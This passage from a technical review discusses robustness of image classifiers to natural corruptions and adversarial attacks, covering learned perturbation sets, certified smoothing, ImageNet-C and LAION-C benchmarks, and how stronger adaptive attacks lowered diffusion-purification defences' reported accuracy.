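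Searching harder for the worst δ doesn't reliably help on these tests. On a shift from dark to bright house numbers, going from one gradient step to ten lowered MAT's accuracy from 81.9% to 75.7%. The test images are ordinary photographs, not selected for the worst δ, and a classifier trained for the worst case may do less well on typical images.

### Snow on road signs, inside and outside the model

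The most direct test uses the same kind of variation that was modelled. Robey and colleagues fitted G to clear and snowy signs from the CURE-TSR dataset, trained the classifier on labelled clear signs, and tested it on new snowy ones. They then repeated the test with a G that had learned snow from ImageNet photographs, without any road signs in its training data.

| Training | G learned from road signs (%) | G learned from ImageNet (%) |
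|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (no G) | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Pixel attacks (no G) | 53.0 | 53.0 |
| MRT | 74.0 | 59.4 |
| MDA | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| MAT | 72.3 | 59.4 |

MDA's gain over ordinary training falls from 22.5 points to 10.2 when the snow comes from a different source. Some of the benefit carries over, but more than half of it depended on having seen matching snow on the same kind of object.

The researchers also tested on more severe conditions than those used to fit G. CURE-TSR grades its conditions from 0 (none) to 5 (a full blizzard, in the case of snow). They fitted G to levels 0 and 2 and tested on levels 3 to 5. Unlike MRT, the two comparison methods also had labelled images from level 2.

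| Test images | Ordinary training (%) | Pixel-attack training (%) | MRT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, level 3 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 88.0 |
| Snow, level 4 | 74.8 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| Snow, level 5 | 60.9 | 61.8 | 70.7 |
| Haze, level 5 | 47.5 | 53.4 | 70.1 |

MRT's lead over the better of the two is small at levels 3 and 4 but grows to 8.9 points at level 5. Its accuracy still drops by 17.3 points between levels 3 and 5. It isn't clear how much of this is extrapolation, because a G fitted to level 2 might already generate snow as heavy as level 3 or 4 at extreme values of δ, and the researchers don't measure how heavy its snow gets.

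They also combined perturbations by feeding the output of one model into another, producing images with both altered brightness and snow, for example. On ImageNet classes with both of these, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 58.3%. With contrast and fog, it rose from 8.4% to 23.2%. The formula gives both models the same δ, so training covers only pairs in which the two values are equal.

In a further test, G learned each corruption on ten ImageNet classes and the classifier trained on fifty others. MDA raised accuracy under snow from 20.9% to 31.1%. The paper's comparison with AugMix is less convincing, because AugMix scored 1.1% under snow and less under two other corruptions. Guessing among fifty classes would give 2%, so something probably went wrong with that baseline. Under fog, where AugMix worked, it beat MDA by 4.5 points.

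All these tests use fixed images, and none lets an attacker search G for the worst snow. They therefore show that model-based training improves average performance in bad weather, which is a weaker claim than its worst-case formula suggests. The snow comparisons also leave out accuracy on clear signs, so we don't know whether model-based training lowers it.

Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, presents the same approach in a chapter based on the 2020 paper and reports gains of up to 15 points on weather harsher than in training. This shouldn't count as separate confirmation, since the method and the road-sign dataset are the same.

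### Learning from matched pairs

A developer who can photograph the same sign in clear weather and in snow has better information, because each pair shows exactly what the snow changed. Wong and Kolter learn from such pairs with a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of three networks:

1. The encoder sees the clear image x and the snowy image x̃, and summarises the difference in a code z.
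2. The prior network sees only x and predicts a bell curve of plausible codes, with mean μ(x) and spread σ(x).
3. The decoder g takes x and z and redraws the snowy image.

Training rewards accurate redrawing and penalises codes that the prior network would find surprising. Without the penalty, the encoder could put each snowy image anywhere in the space of codes, and there would be no compact region to search. With it, the perturbation set is everything the decoder can draw from codes near the prior's centre:

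S(x) = { g(μ(x) + σ(x)·u, x) : ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε }

The researchers choose ε as the distance to the farthest code of any real pair in a validation set.

They propose two criteria for a good learned set. The set should contain a close approximation to each real perturbed image, so that an attack search doesn't miss perturbations that actually occur. Real perturbations should also be likely under random sampling, which matters for data augmentation. They prove that training the autoencoder well enough bounds the error on both criteria. Training may not need many pairs. When they trained the model to rotate, shift and scale handwritten digits, one altered copy of each digit gave about the same approximation error as an unlimited number.

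### Corruptions and lighting

Wong and Kolter built a single learned set for CIFAR-10 from twelve corruptions, including snow, fog, several blurs and JPEG compression, all at the highest severity. They held out three others (Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for testing. The last two columns give accuracy when an attacker searches the learned set for the worst corruption. A radius of 3.9 covers half of the real corruptions' codes, and 10.2 covers three-quarters.

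| Training | Clean (%) | Twelve modelled (%) | Three held out (%) | Worst case, 3.9 (%) | Worst case, 10.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| AugMix | 92.0 | 68.8 | 82.9 | 34.4 | 16.8 |
| L2 attacks | 90.8 | 74.4 | 82.8 | 48.1 | 20.6 |
| The corrupted images themselves | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Random samples from the learned set | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
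| Attacks within the learned set | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

On the modelled corruptions, adversarial training with the learned set scores 15.9 points higher than the best method that had no corrupted images. The lead falls to 7.0 points on the three held-out corruptions, so the learned set also helps outside its own range, but less. One of the held-out corruptions, Gaussian blur, is closely related to a blur in the learned set.

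Training on random samples works nearly as well as training on attacks in every column but the last, where the test also searches for the worst corruption at a large radius. The paper's text overstates one gain over training on the corrupted images. It compares 66% at radius 3.9 with 17.8%, which is the figure for radius 10.2. At radius 3.9, the two figures are 66.1% and 37.2%.

For lighting, the researchers used a dataset of about a thousand indoor scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions, and trained networks to label the material at each pixel. Networks trained on the real photographs labelled 45.2% of pixels correctly under real lighting and 27.1% under the worst lighting in the learned set. Networks trained adversarially with the learned set scored 41.7% and 35.4%, so their accuracy was 3.5 points lower under real lighting but 8.3 points higher in the worst case. The test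 scenes were new, but no test used a kind of lighting outside the dataset.

### Changes the model leaves out and changes it wrongly includes

Let T(x) be the set of all changes that real snow can make to a photograph x of a sign, and S(x) the set of changes that the model can make. S(x) can omit some of the changes in T(x), and it can include changes outside T(x) that never occur or that destroy the sign's meaning.

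Suppose a classifier withstands everything in S(x) for a share R_S of signs, and T(x) goes beyond S(x) for a share m of them. Its true robust accuracy then satisfies

R_T ≥ R_S − m

because every sign that withstands S, and whose real snow lies within S, is safe. With R_S at 60% and m at 10%, at least half the signs are safe in real snow. If m reaches 60%, nothing is left of the guarantee, although the classifier may still do well.

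Taken literally, m is close to 100% for any learned model. The images that an eight-number δ can produce form a surface of at most eight dimensions, while a 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 values, so a real snowy photograph will almost never lie exactly on that surface. Wong and Kolter's first criterion therefore requires only a close approximation. To get a guarantee, a developer would also have to show that the classifier withstands the remaining difference between the generated snow and the real snow.

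Omissions are dangerous because tests based on the model can't detect them. A test that searches S for the worst snow will give a good score however much of T is missing from S. Robey and colleagues found the drop from 74.5% to 62.2% with snow learned from ImageNet only because they had real snowy signs to test on.

Including too much in the perturbation model causes a different problem. If the decoder can draw snow that covers the whole sign, the network is trained to label a white rectangle "stop", which it can only do by guessing from the background. In tests, such images make the classifier look worse than it is. At the full radius, Wong and Kolter's lighting attack begins to cast dark shadows that hide the objects.

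Their method for choosing ε makes this kind of error more likely, since one unusual pair can determine the radius used for all of them. For corruptions, ε is 28, although three-quarters of the codes are within 10.2. They prefer a set that is too large to one that understates the threat, and on CIFAR-10 clean accuracy was still only 0.6 points below that of ordinary training.

Their theory doesn't limit how extreme the extra images can be. A decoder can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong in a tiny region of codes. They illustrate this with a function that has a spike of height a and a width that shrinks as 1/a². When a is 100, the average error is below 0.01. Random samples would almost never land on the spike, but a gradient search might well find it.

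One way to soften this is to ignore the rarest perturbations. In another chapter of *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, the classifier has to be right on all but a small share ρ of perturbations. Lowering ρ brings this requirement closer to the worst case, which raises adversarial accuracy and lowers clean accuracy. The experiments perturb pixels directly, but the idea would also suit a learned set of perturbations whose extremes aren't trusted. However, an attacker who can choose the perturbation would look for the ones that training ignored.

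### What a certificate covers

An attack search can miss bad perturbations, so Wong and Kolter also compute certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation within a given radius changes the answer. They use randomised smoothing, which replaces the classifier's answer with a vote:

1. Draw 10,000 random codes from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Redraw the image with each code and classify every version.
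3. Take the most common answer, and compute a lower limit p on its true share of the vote.
4. If p is above one half, certify the answer for all codes within a radius of σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

With σ = 1.22 and p = 90%, the radius is 1.22 × 1.28, or about 1.6. Even if all 10,000 samples agree, the certified radius is only about 3.2σ, because that doesn't prove p is exactly 100%. Each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

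| σ | Clean (%) | Twelve modelled (%) | Three held out (%) | Certified, 2.7 (%) | Certified, 3.9 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 93.8 | 92.5 | 84.2 | 34.7 | 0.0 |
| 1.22 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.9 | 66.1 | 15.3 |
| 3.19 | 86.7 | 84.7 | 65.0 | 86.7 | 39.4 |

The certified accuracy of 86.7% at radius 2.7 in the last row is hard to believe and may be a misprint. It equals the clean accuracy, so every correctly classified image would have to have received at least 80% of the vote. Yet more than half of these images fail at radius 3.9, which requires about 89%.

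The certificates do not cover snow. Corruptions lie at different distances from the centre of the code space, and a radius of 5 still excludes snow, frost and fog. A radius of 3.9 covers mostly defocus blur and JPEG compression. A radius of 10.2 would cover much more, but certified accuracy at that radius is zero for all three values of σ. Summarising the result as "39.4% certified against common corruptions" would therefore be misleading.

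Certified accuracy also doesn't measure robustness to corruptions outside the learned set. The network with σ = 3.19 has the highest certified accuracy but gets 65.0% on the three held-out corruptions, compared with 68.1% for a network with ordinary training.

The vote in the proof also differs from the vote a car could run. The proof starts from the clear image x and shows that the winner stays the same when the code moves from 0 to u, so it concerns versions of the form g(u + noise, x), with μ and σ omitted for brevity. A camera in a snowstorm supplies only the snowy image g(u, x), and adding random snow to that gives g(noise, g(u, x)), which is generally a different image. For rotations the two would match, because turning a sign by 10° and then by 5° is the same as turning it by 15°. Learned snow needn't add up this way, so the certificate doesn't automatically apply to the car's answer.

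The lighting certificates are weaker still. Wong and Kolter certify 12.4% of pixels at a radius that covers half of the lighting changes in the data. The smoothed network classifies 30.7% of pixels correctly under real lighting, compared with 37.2% for a network trained under a single fixed light.

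## Common corruption benchmarks and the overlap between training and test

The three corruptions that Wong and Kolter held out also belong to ImageNet-C, the standard test of robustness to random corruptions. ImageNet-C lets developers tune their networks on all three before the final test. The difficulty of that test depends on how much its corruptions differ from those already used to train or tune the network, and researchers have since found ways to measure this difference.

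### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying fifteen kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs:

- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- Digital: contrast, elastic warping, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions comes in five severities, which makes 75 tests. The corruptions are random, so the scores are weak evidence of robustness to attacks that optimise the same effects, as the ImageNet-UA results showed.

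The rules discourage training on the fifteen test corruptions and ask researchers to say so if they did. They allow training on other distortions, such as uniform noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich also supply four extra corruptions for tuning, one per group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

The score for a corruption c divides the network's errors by those of AlexNet:

CE(c) = 100 × (E₁ + … + E₅) / (A₁ + … + A₅)

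Here E₁ to E₅ are the network's error rates at the five severities, and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. The mean over the fifteen corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 76.7, which means it makes roughly three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet.

A second score, the relative mCE, subtracts each network's error on clean images before comparing it with AlexNet. ResNet-50 scores 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet. If a corruption raised AlexNet's error from 43.5% (its real clean error) to 80%, and ResNet-50's from 23.9% to 61%, ResNet-50's corruption error would be 61/80, or 76, but its relative score would be 37.1/36.5, or 102. The corruption adds slightly more error to ResNet-50, whose total is lower only because its clean error is lower.

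Dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts for difficulty, and Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that any baseline would do, even one that gets every image wrong. A specialist would be a more informative baseline. If its error on this corruption were 30%, ResNet-50 would have to improve by 31 points to match it. If the specialist's error were 58%, the gap would be only 3 points. The corruption error is 76 in both cases. Dividing ResNet-50's accuracy by the specialist's, as UAR does, gives 56 in the first case and 93 in the second.

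### Training on one noise and testing on another

Allowing uniform noise in training makes a test that includes Gaussian noise easier only if learning to handle one type of noise helps with another.

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, found that training on one distortion gave almost no help with others. They trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch on each of several distortions, using sixteen everyday classes such as dog and chair. Each network beat human observers on the distortion it was trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa, even though the two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

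Training on more kinds of distortion did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks on eight distortions each, leaving out uniform noise for one and salt-and-pepper noise for the other. Both networks did well on all eight, but scored only 11% to 14% on the noise left out of their training. Random guessing scores 6.25% and a specialist network over 70%, so the regret is at least 56 points.

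Two years later, *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) reported nearly the opposite. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on half clean and half noisy images, and found that well-tuned Gaussian or speckle noise was enough to match or beat almost every earlier method on ImageNet-C. They also found that the strength of the training noise was crucial, and pointed out that Geirhos and colleagues had used far stronger noise.

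Part of this gain does not measure robustness to unseen corruptions, because Gaussian noise is one of the fifteen test corruptions, and Rusak and colleagues chose their noise strengths from nine values inspired by those in ImageNet-C. However, they also developed a version that learns the most harmful noise during training, and it did equally well on the non-noise corruptions. When they let this learned noise form small local patterns, robustness to snow improved. They note that the patterns look like snow, which suggests that resemblance between training and test corruptions matters even when the corruptions have different names.

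### Measuring overlap with specialists

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, turned this kind of transfer into a number. For two corruptions, they train three identical networks: m₁ on the first corruption, m₂ on the second, and m₀ on clean images only. Let R₁(m) be a network's accuracy under corruption 1 divided by its clean accuracy, and R₂(m) the same for corruption 2. The overlap is

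O = max{ 0, ½ · [ (R₂(m₁) − R₂(m₀)) / (R₂(m₂) − R₂(m₀)) + (R₁(m₂) − R₁(m₀)) / (R₁(m₁) − R₁(m₀)) ] }

Each fraction is the share of a specialist's gain that the other specialist also gets. For example, suppose R₂ is 0.5 for the clean network, 0.9 for the specialist m₂ and 0.7 for m₁. Training on corruption 1 then gives half of m₂'s gain on corruption 2. If training on corruption 2 gives only a fifth of m₁'s gain on corruption 1, the overlap is the average of the two fractions, 0.35. The average doesn't show which corruption's training helps more with the other, and the cut-off at zero obscures cases where training on one corruption reduces robustness to the other.

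On ImageNet-100, the three noises overlapped strongly, and the larger group of corruptions that damage texture (noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG) overlapped to a lesser degree. Noises, blurs and pixelation make up eight of the fifteen corruptions, so a method that helps with texture damage can lower the mCE substantially without helping much with other corruptions.

Laugros and colleagues also looked for corruptions that overlap with none of the fifteen, and found two. Border paints over the edges of the image with a single shade, and obstruction covers a random square. The table gives corruption errors for ResNet-50 networks, so lower is better.

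| Training | Eight most overlapping | Other seven | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Ordinary and stylised images | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| Learned noise (Rusak and colleagues) | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

DeepAugment has the best results on ImageNet-C but the worst on both of the new corruptions, where it does worse than a model with no special training. AugMix is the only method that doesn't do worse than that baseline on the new corruptions.

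### Distance between augmentations and corruptions

Developers usually train with data augmentation, which applies random mixtures of simple changes to the training images, and they remove any change that appears in the test. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed why this may not prevent overlap between training and test. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 without motion blur and tested them on motion-blurred images. Colour changes in training gave no benefit, but geometric changes helped a lot. The training method overlays several altered copies of an image, and a stack of slightly shifted copies looks like motion blur.

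To measure such resemblances, they describe each change t by its average effect on the last hidden layer of a classifier:

f(t) = E over x of [ φ(t(x)) − φ(x) ]

where φ(x) is the layer's list of activations for image x. The minimal sample distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

d = min over a ∈ A of ‖ f(a) − E over c of [ f(c) ] ‖

where A is a large random sample of the changes that the augmentation method makes and c is a random instance of the corruption. Mintun and colleagues used 100,000 sampled augmentations, 100 instances of the corruption and 100 images.

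The minimum distance matters because a network can learn from rare examples. In one experiment, the training images had a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, and error under impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise was almost zero. The distance from the corruption to the average augmentation can be large even when one of the augmentations is close. For example, if the corruption is at (4, 0) in a two-dimensional feature space and the augmentations are at (4, 1), (−4, 0) and (0, 5), the average augmentation is at (0, 2), about 4.5 from the corruption, while the nearest augmentation is 1 away.

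Mintun and colleagues trained a network on each of the 512 possible subsets of nine basic image augmentations. For each corruption in the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C, they compared each network's error with the distance between its augmentations and the corruption. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for twelve of the fifteen corruptions, so networks whose augmentations were closer to a corruption generally made fewer errors on it. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it already varies a lot between ordinary photographs. Published augmentation methods mostly followed the same trend.

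### A second benchmark of dissimilar corruptions

If closeness explains the gains on ImageNet-C, those gains should shrink on dissimilar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues wrote thirty new corruptions and kept the ten furthest from ImageNet-C in the feature space. The result, ImageNet-C̄ (read "C-bar"), includes sparkles, checkerboards and several unusual types of noise. They set the severities so that both benchmarks would be equally hard for a network with standard training, and chose the corruptions before looking at how any augmentation method performed.

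Patch Gaussian, which adds Gaussian noise to square patches of the training images, shows the effect most clearly. On ImageNet-C, it lowers a ResNet-50's error by 8.8 points, from 58.1% to 49.3%. On the new set, it lowers the error by only 1.1 points, from 57.7% to 56.6%. Most of that reduction comes from one corruption, blue noise sample. The average reduction on the other nine is 0.3 points.

| Augmentation | Gain on ImageNet-C (points) | Gain on ImageNet-C̄ (points) |
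|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylised images | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix are practically tied on ImageNet-C, but AugMix is ahead by 4.2 points on the new set. AugMix uses a broader range of augmentations, so it is more likely to include some that resemble a corruption nobody planned for.

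The shrinkage is unlikely to mean that the new set is simply harder, because five robust networks that don't rely mainly on augmentation had similar or lower error on it, with a largest increase of 1.1 points. But distance doesn't fully explain the shrinkage. Training on stylised images lost two-thirds of its gain even though these images don't obviously resemble any ImageNet-C corruption. Mintun and colleagues suggest that this training mainly helps with changes to fine texture. The corruption called "blue noise sample" is also far from ImageNet-C by their measure, though they admit that it is conceptually similar to impulse noise.

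Mintun and colleagues also consider the four extra corruptions in ImageNet-C too similar to the fifteen test corruptions to be useful for validation. They propose treating corruptions like any other small dataset, with separate and dissimilar groups for validation and testing. Wong and Kolter's held-out score came from three of the four extra corruptions, so it might have been lower on less similar ones.

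### When nobody knows what was in the training data

These comparisons all assume that the developer knows which corruptions the network was trained on. That was realistic for networks trained only on ImageNet's fairly clean photographs. Many newer models are trained on billions of web images, including blurred, noisy, snowy and heavily compressed ones.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested how much this exposure can matter, using artistic styles instead of corruptions. The researchers retrained CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, on a web collection after filtering out renditions such as drawings and paintings. They compared it with CLIP trained on an equally large random sample, in which an estimated 8% to 14% of images were renditions. The model trained on the filtered data was consistently worse at recognising objects in renditions. Much of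 CLIP's apparent ability to handle new styles therefore came from having seen them in training. This kind of experiment controls what the model has seen, but it requires access to the training data and enough computing power to retrain the model.

The older corruption families remain in use for web-trained models. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) tests vision-language models on noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions, and reports smaller accuracy losses with its method. It compares the same model with and without the method, so earlier exposure to these corruptions affects both versions. The comparison can still show that the method helps, but not that either version can handle corruptions it has never seen.

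### LAION-C

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, tried to restore the test by inventing distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web. LAION is a family of huge web-image collections used for pretraining. The benchmark has six distortions:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with a small picture of similar colour.
- Vertical lines redraws the image as short, bent strokes.
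- Glitched shifts blocks of the image sideways and separates the colour channels.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.
- Geometric shapes covers the image with circles, stars and squares.
- Stickers covers it with small patches from other photographs.

Applying each corruption at five strengths to 4,368 photographs in sixteen classes gives 131,040 images. Li and colleagues set the highest strength so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer would do no better than guessing.

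For a human baseline, 19 students viewed each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to pick one of sixteen icons. They gave 11,400 answers in total. To check that the images were still recognisable in principle, the researchers fine-tuned a vision transformer (ViT-huge) on all six distortions. Results are accuracies in per cent.

| Distortion | Best person | EVA-giant | ViT-huge | ViT-huge, fine-tuned on the distortions |
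|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 58.0 | 48.8 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 55.3 | 53.6 | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 78.7 | 70.8 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 63.4 | 97.2 | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 40.4 | 81.0 | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 35.7 | 53.4 | 24.6 | 67.4 |

EVA-giant, the best model, averages 67.5%, compared with 47.0% for the average person and 55.2% for the best. Each student saw only two of the distortions, so the 55.2% combines scores from different people. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, scored 54.1% and 50.2% on a sample of the images. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform people on unfamiliar distortions. EVA-giant's lead comes entirely from the last three distortions in the table. At the strongest level, shapes and stickers hide more than 90% of the object, and the researchers suspect that models identify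 it from what remains of the background.

Unlike AlexNet, the fine-tuned network is a strong reference, and ViT-huge averages 30 points below it. ViT-huge is less accurate on mosaic than on vertical lines, but its regret is larger on vertical lines (42 points against 35), so it is missing more of the attainable robustness there.

The evidence that LAION-C's distortions are new to web-trained models is suggestive, not conclusive. Li and colleagues easily found images resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions in LAION. They also measured the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much the features of two image collections differ, and got about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. Their third argument, that models find LAION-C harder, is weak because covering 90% of an object makes any image hard to classify, even if the covering is familiar.

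A training method can also introduce a distortion that the training images don't contain. EVA learned partly by filling in hidden patches of images, and Li and colleagues suggest that this may explain why such models handle covered objects well. BEiT-v2-large also learned from hidden patches, but its results are mixed, at 43.8% on stickers and only 11.8% on geometric shapes. A larger collection of web images doesn't guarantee a better score either. One base-sized transformer pretrained on about two billion web images averages 36.4%, while one pretrained on the much smaller ImageNet-21k averages 47.1%, although the two also differ in patch size and training.

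LAION-C may also end up in training data, because its images and code are public and later web collections could include them. Li and colleagues ask others not to train on it, but a developer who collects billions of images automatically may include it without noticing.

### Reporting similarity with the score

Patch Gaussian contains no motion blur, snow or fog, so its results on those corruptions count as held out under the usual rules, which compare names. But it loses seven-eighths of its gain on ImageNet-C̄, which shows that corruptions with different names can still be too similar for a held-out test. A corruption is really held out only if training has not already prepared the network for something very similar, and a tester has to measure that. The same problem arises with warps that lie inside a perceptual training set.

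The available measures suit different situations. The overlapping score is the most direct because it measures transfer between corruptions, but it requires training a specialist for each one. This took Laugros and colleagues two weeks on one GPU for the ImageNet-C corruptions on a 100-class dataset. The minimal sample distance needs no specialists, but it requires a procedure for sampling the training changes, which a web collection doesn't provide. The Fréchet distance works on a web collection, but a single figure for all of LAION-C is too coarse to determine whether stickers are more familiar than mosaics.

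According to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), augmentation remains a dominant approach to corruption robustness. An mCE alone doesn't show whether a method's gains depend on how close the test corruptions are to its augmentations, so papers that use augmentation could report that distance next to the gain for each corruption. If the gains were large only at short distances, readers would know not to expect much from the method against a new corruption.

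## Defences that clean or reject inputs, and how stronger tests changed their scores

Purification cleans each input and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. It does not need to train on perturbations, and without training perturbations a tester cannot measure how far the test ones are from them. A classifier with a reject option may train on one kind of perturbation, and it refuses to answer when its confidence is low. Developers of both kinds of defence have reported high accuracy on held-out attacks, but much of that accuracy disappeared when other researchers used stronger attacks.

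### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures a little at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one as a cleaning stage. Their method, DiffPure, has three steps:

1. Add random noise z to the input, giving √α · x + √(1 − α) · z.
2. Run the diffusion model to remove the noise in many small steps, each with some fresh randomness.
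3. Classify the cleaned image with an existing classifier.

The diffusion time t*, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of noise. With the usual settings and pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, t* = 0.1 multiplies the pixel values by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. An attack of size 8/255 is 0.063 on this scale, so the noise is about five times as large.

Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean ones. But too much noise erases the object, so t* has to be a compromise. In their tests, the best value ranged from 0.075 to 0.15 depending on the attack. DiffPure is never trained on an attack, but its developer still needs to know roughly how large the perturbations will be, which makes it a partial-knowledge defence.

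### The original scores

For held-out attacks, Nie and colleagues reused the CIFAR-10 results that Laidlaw and colleagues published for ResNet-50 networks and added their own results. All figures are robust accuracies in per cent.

| Attack | Specialist | Perceptual training, self-bounded | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 8/255 | 49.0 | 30.2 | 70.0 |
| L2, 1 | 47.8 | 34.9 | 70.9 |
| Warping | 53.9 | 46.4 | 55.0 |

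DiffPure also had the highest clean accuracy, 88.2%. Dividing its accuracies under attack by the specialists' accuracies, as UAR does, would give scores of 143, 148 and 102. Scores above 100 mean that it beat networks trained on the attack being tested. The defence might be remarkably good, but a weak attack would give the same result.

The table's omissions also make DiffPure look better. It leaves out two scores under warping, 64.5% for perceptual training with AlexNet and 76.1% for the retrained warping specialist. It also leaves out Laidlaw and colleagues' fourth attack, recolouring, and Nie and colleagues acknowledge that DiffPure can't defend against colour-related corruptions.

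They also used AutoAttack on 512 images to compare DiffPure with adversarially trained networks on the attacks those networks had trained for. On CIFAR-10, with L∞ changes of 8/255, DiffPure scored 70.6%, and the best adversarially trained network of the same design, trained without extra data, scored 65.2%. On ImageNet at 4/255, with a ResNet-50, DiffPure scored 40.9% and the best adversarially trained network scored 37.9%.

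In one of the DiffPure paper's own experiments, a version that removed the noise without fresh randomness scored 39.9% on CIFAR-10, against 70.6% for the random version. This suggested a possible problem, because the randomness that raised the score may have disrupted the attack rather than protected the classifier.

### What Lee and Kim changed

A white-box attack needs the gradient of the whole defence, including dozens of denoising steps, and storing all of them takes more memory than most machines have. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards. This method needs little memory, but numerical errors can make the gradient inaccurate.

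In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) attacked a shortened copy of the purifier. The copy removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, so an ordinary gradient calculation fits in memory. They ran 200 steps of projected gradient descent, averaging the gradient over 20 random noise draws at each step.

Their results and the original one show how the two changes interact. The figures are DiffPure's accuracies on CIFAR-10 under L∞ changes of 8/255.

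| Attack | Adjoint gradients (%) | Gradients from the shortened copy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 70.6 | 63.6 |
| Projected gradient descent with averaging | 74.4 | 46.8 |

AutoAttack looks stronger than projected gradient descent when the attacks use adjoint gradients, but with better gradients projected gradient descent is stronger by 16.8 points. Anyone comparing the two in 2022 would therefore have chosen the weaker attack.

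The scores of other purifiers fell as far or further. GDMP, which guides the diffusion model to keep the cleaned image similar to the input, dropped from 75.6% to 24.1%. DISCO, which doesn't use diffusion, dropped from 47.2% to zero. The older, weaker attack had also failed to reveal that one kind of guidance made GDMP less robust. GDMP scored about the same with that guidance (74.0%) as with none (75.2%) under the older attack, but 6.9% with it and 38.4% with none under the new one.

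Lee and Kim found that purification can also harm a robust classifier. Placing a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained network lowered accuracy from 69.0% to 58.2%, although Nie and colleagues had reported that the combination helped.

### Later tests of the purifier

*ADBM* (2024) describes a stronger adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the purifier it is run against. DiffPure with a larger classifier had an accuracy of 71.3% in the original test and 51.1% in Lee and Kim's. This attack lowered it to 45.8%.

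DiffPure cleans an image differently each time, but earlier tests cleaned the final attacked image only once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *DiffHammer* that a single trial understates the risk, because an attacker can submit the same image again. If the defence gets an attacked image right in 90% of trials, it has only a 35% chance of getting it right in all of ten trials (0.9¹⁰).

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) combined repeated trials with better gradients. They found that earlier attack code used too few noise draws and that rounding could make the time steps in the gradient calculation differ from the purifier's. After they fixed these problems, robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. They also explain that cleaning may not return a natural image of the right class because the denoiser is itself a neural network. An attack can follow gradients through it and make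 it produce an image that the classifier gets wrong.

Taking a majority vote over several cleaned copies of an input restored part of the robustness. Kassis and colleagues then defeated the vote with low-frequency perturbations, which change neighbouring pixels together and are harder to remove with noise. *TARO* (2026) reports a score of 0.0% under this attack for DiffPure-EDM, a version of DiffPure that uses a different diffusion model.

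| Test | Main change | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | – | 71.3 |
| Lee and Kim | Better gradients, another attack | 51.1 |
| *ADBM* | Stronger adaptive attack | 45.8 |
| *TARO* | Low-frequency perturbations | 0.0 |

Only the first three rows measure the same thing. Kassis and colleagues got 17.19% under a stricter rule, which counts an image as lost if one of several cleaned copies fails. The low-frequency attack has no Lp limit and relies on perceptual similarity, so the failure in the last row reflects a different perturbation set as well as a better search. That failure matters just as much for a defence meant to resist attacks of any kind. Lee and Kim's main comparison leaves out warping, so it doesn't show how much of the original 55.0% would remain.

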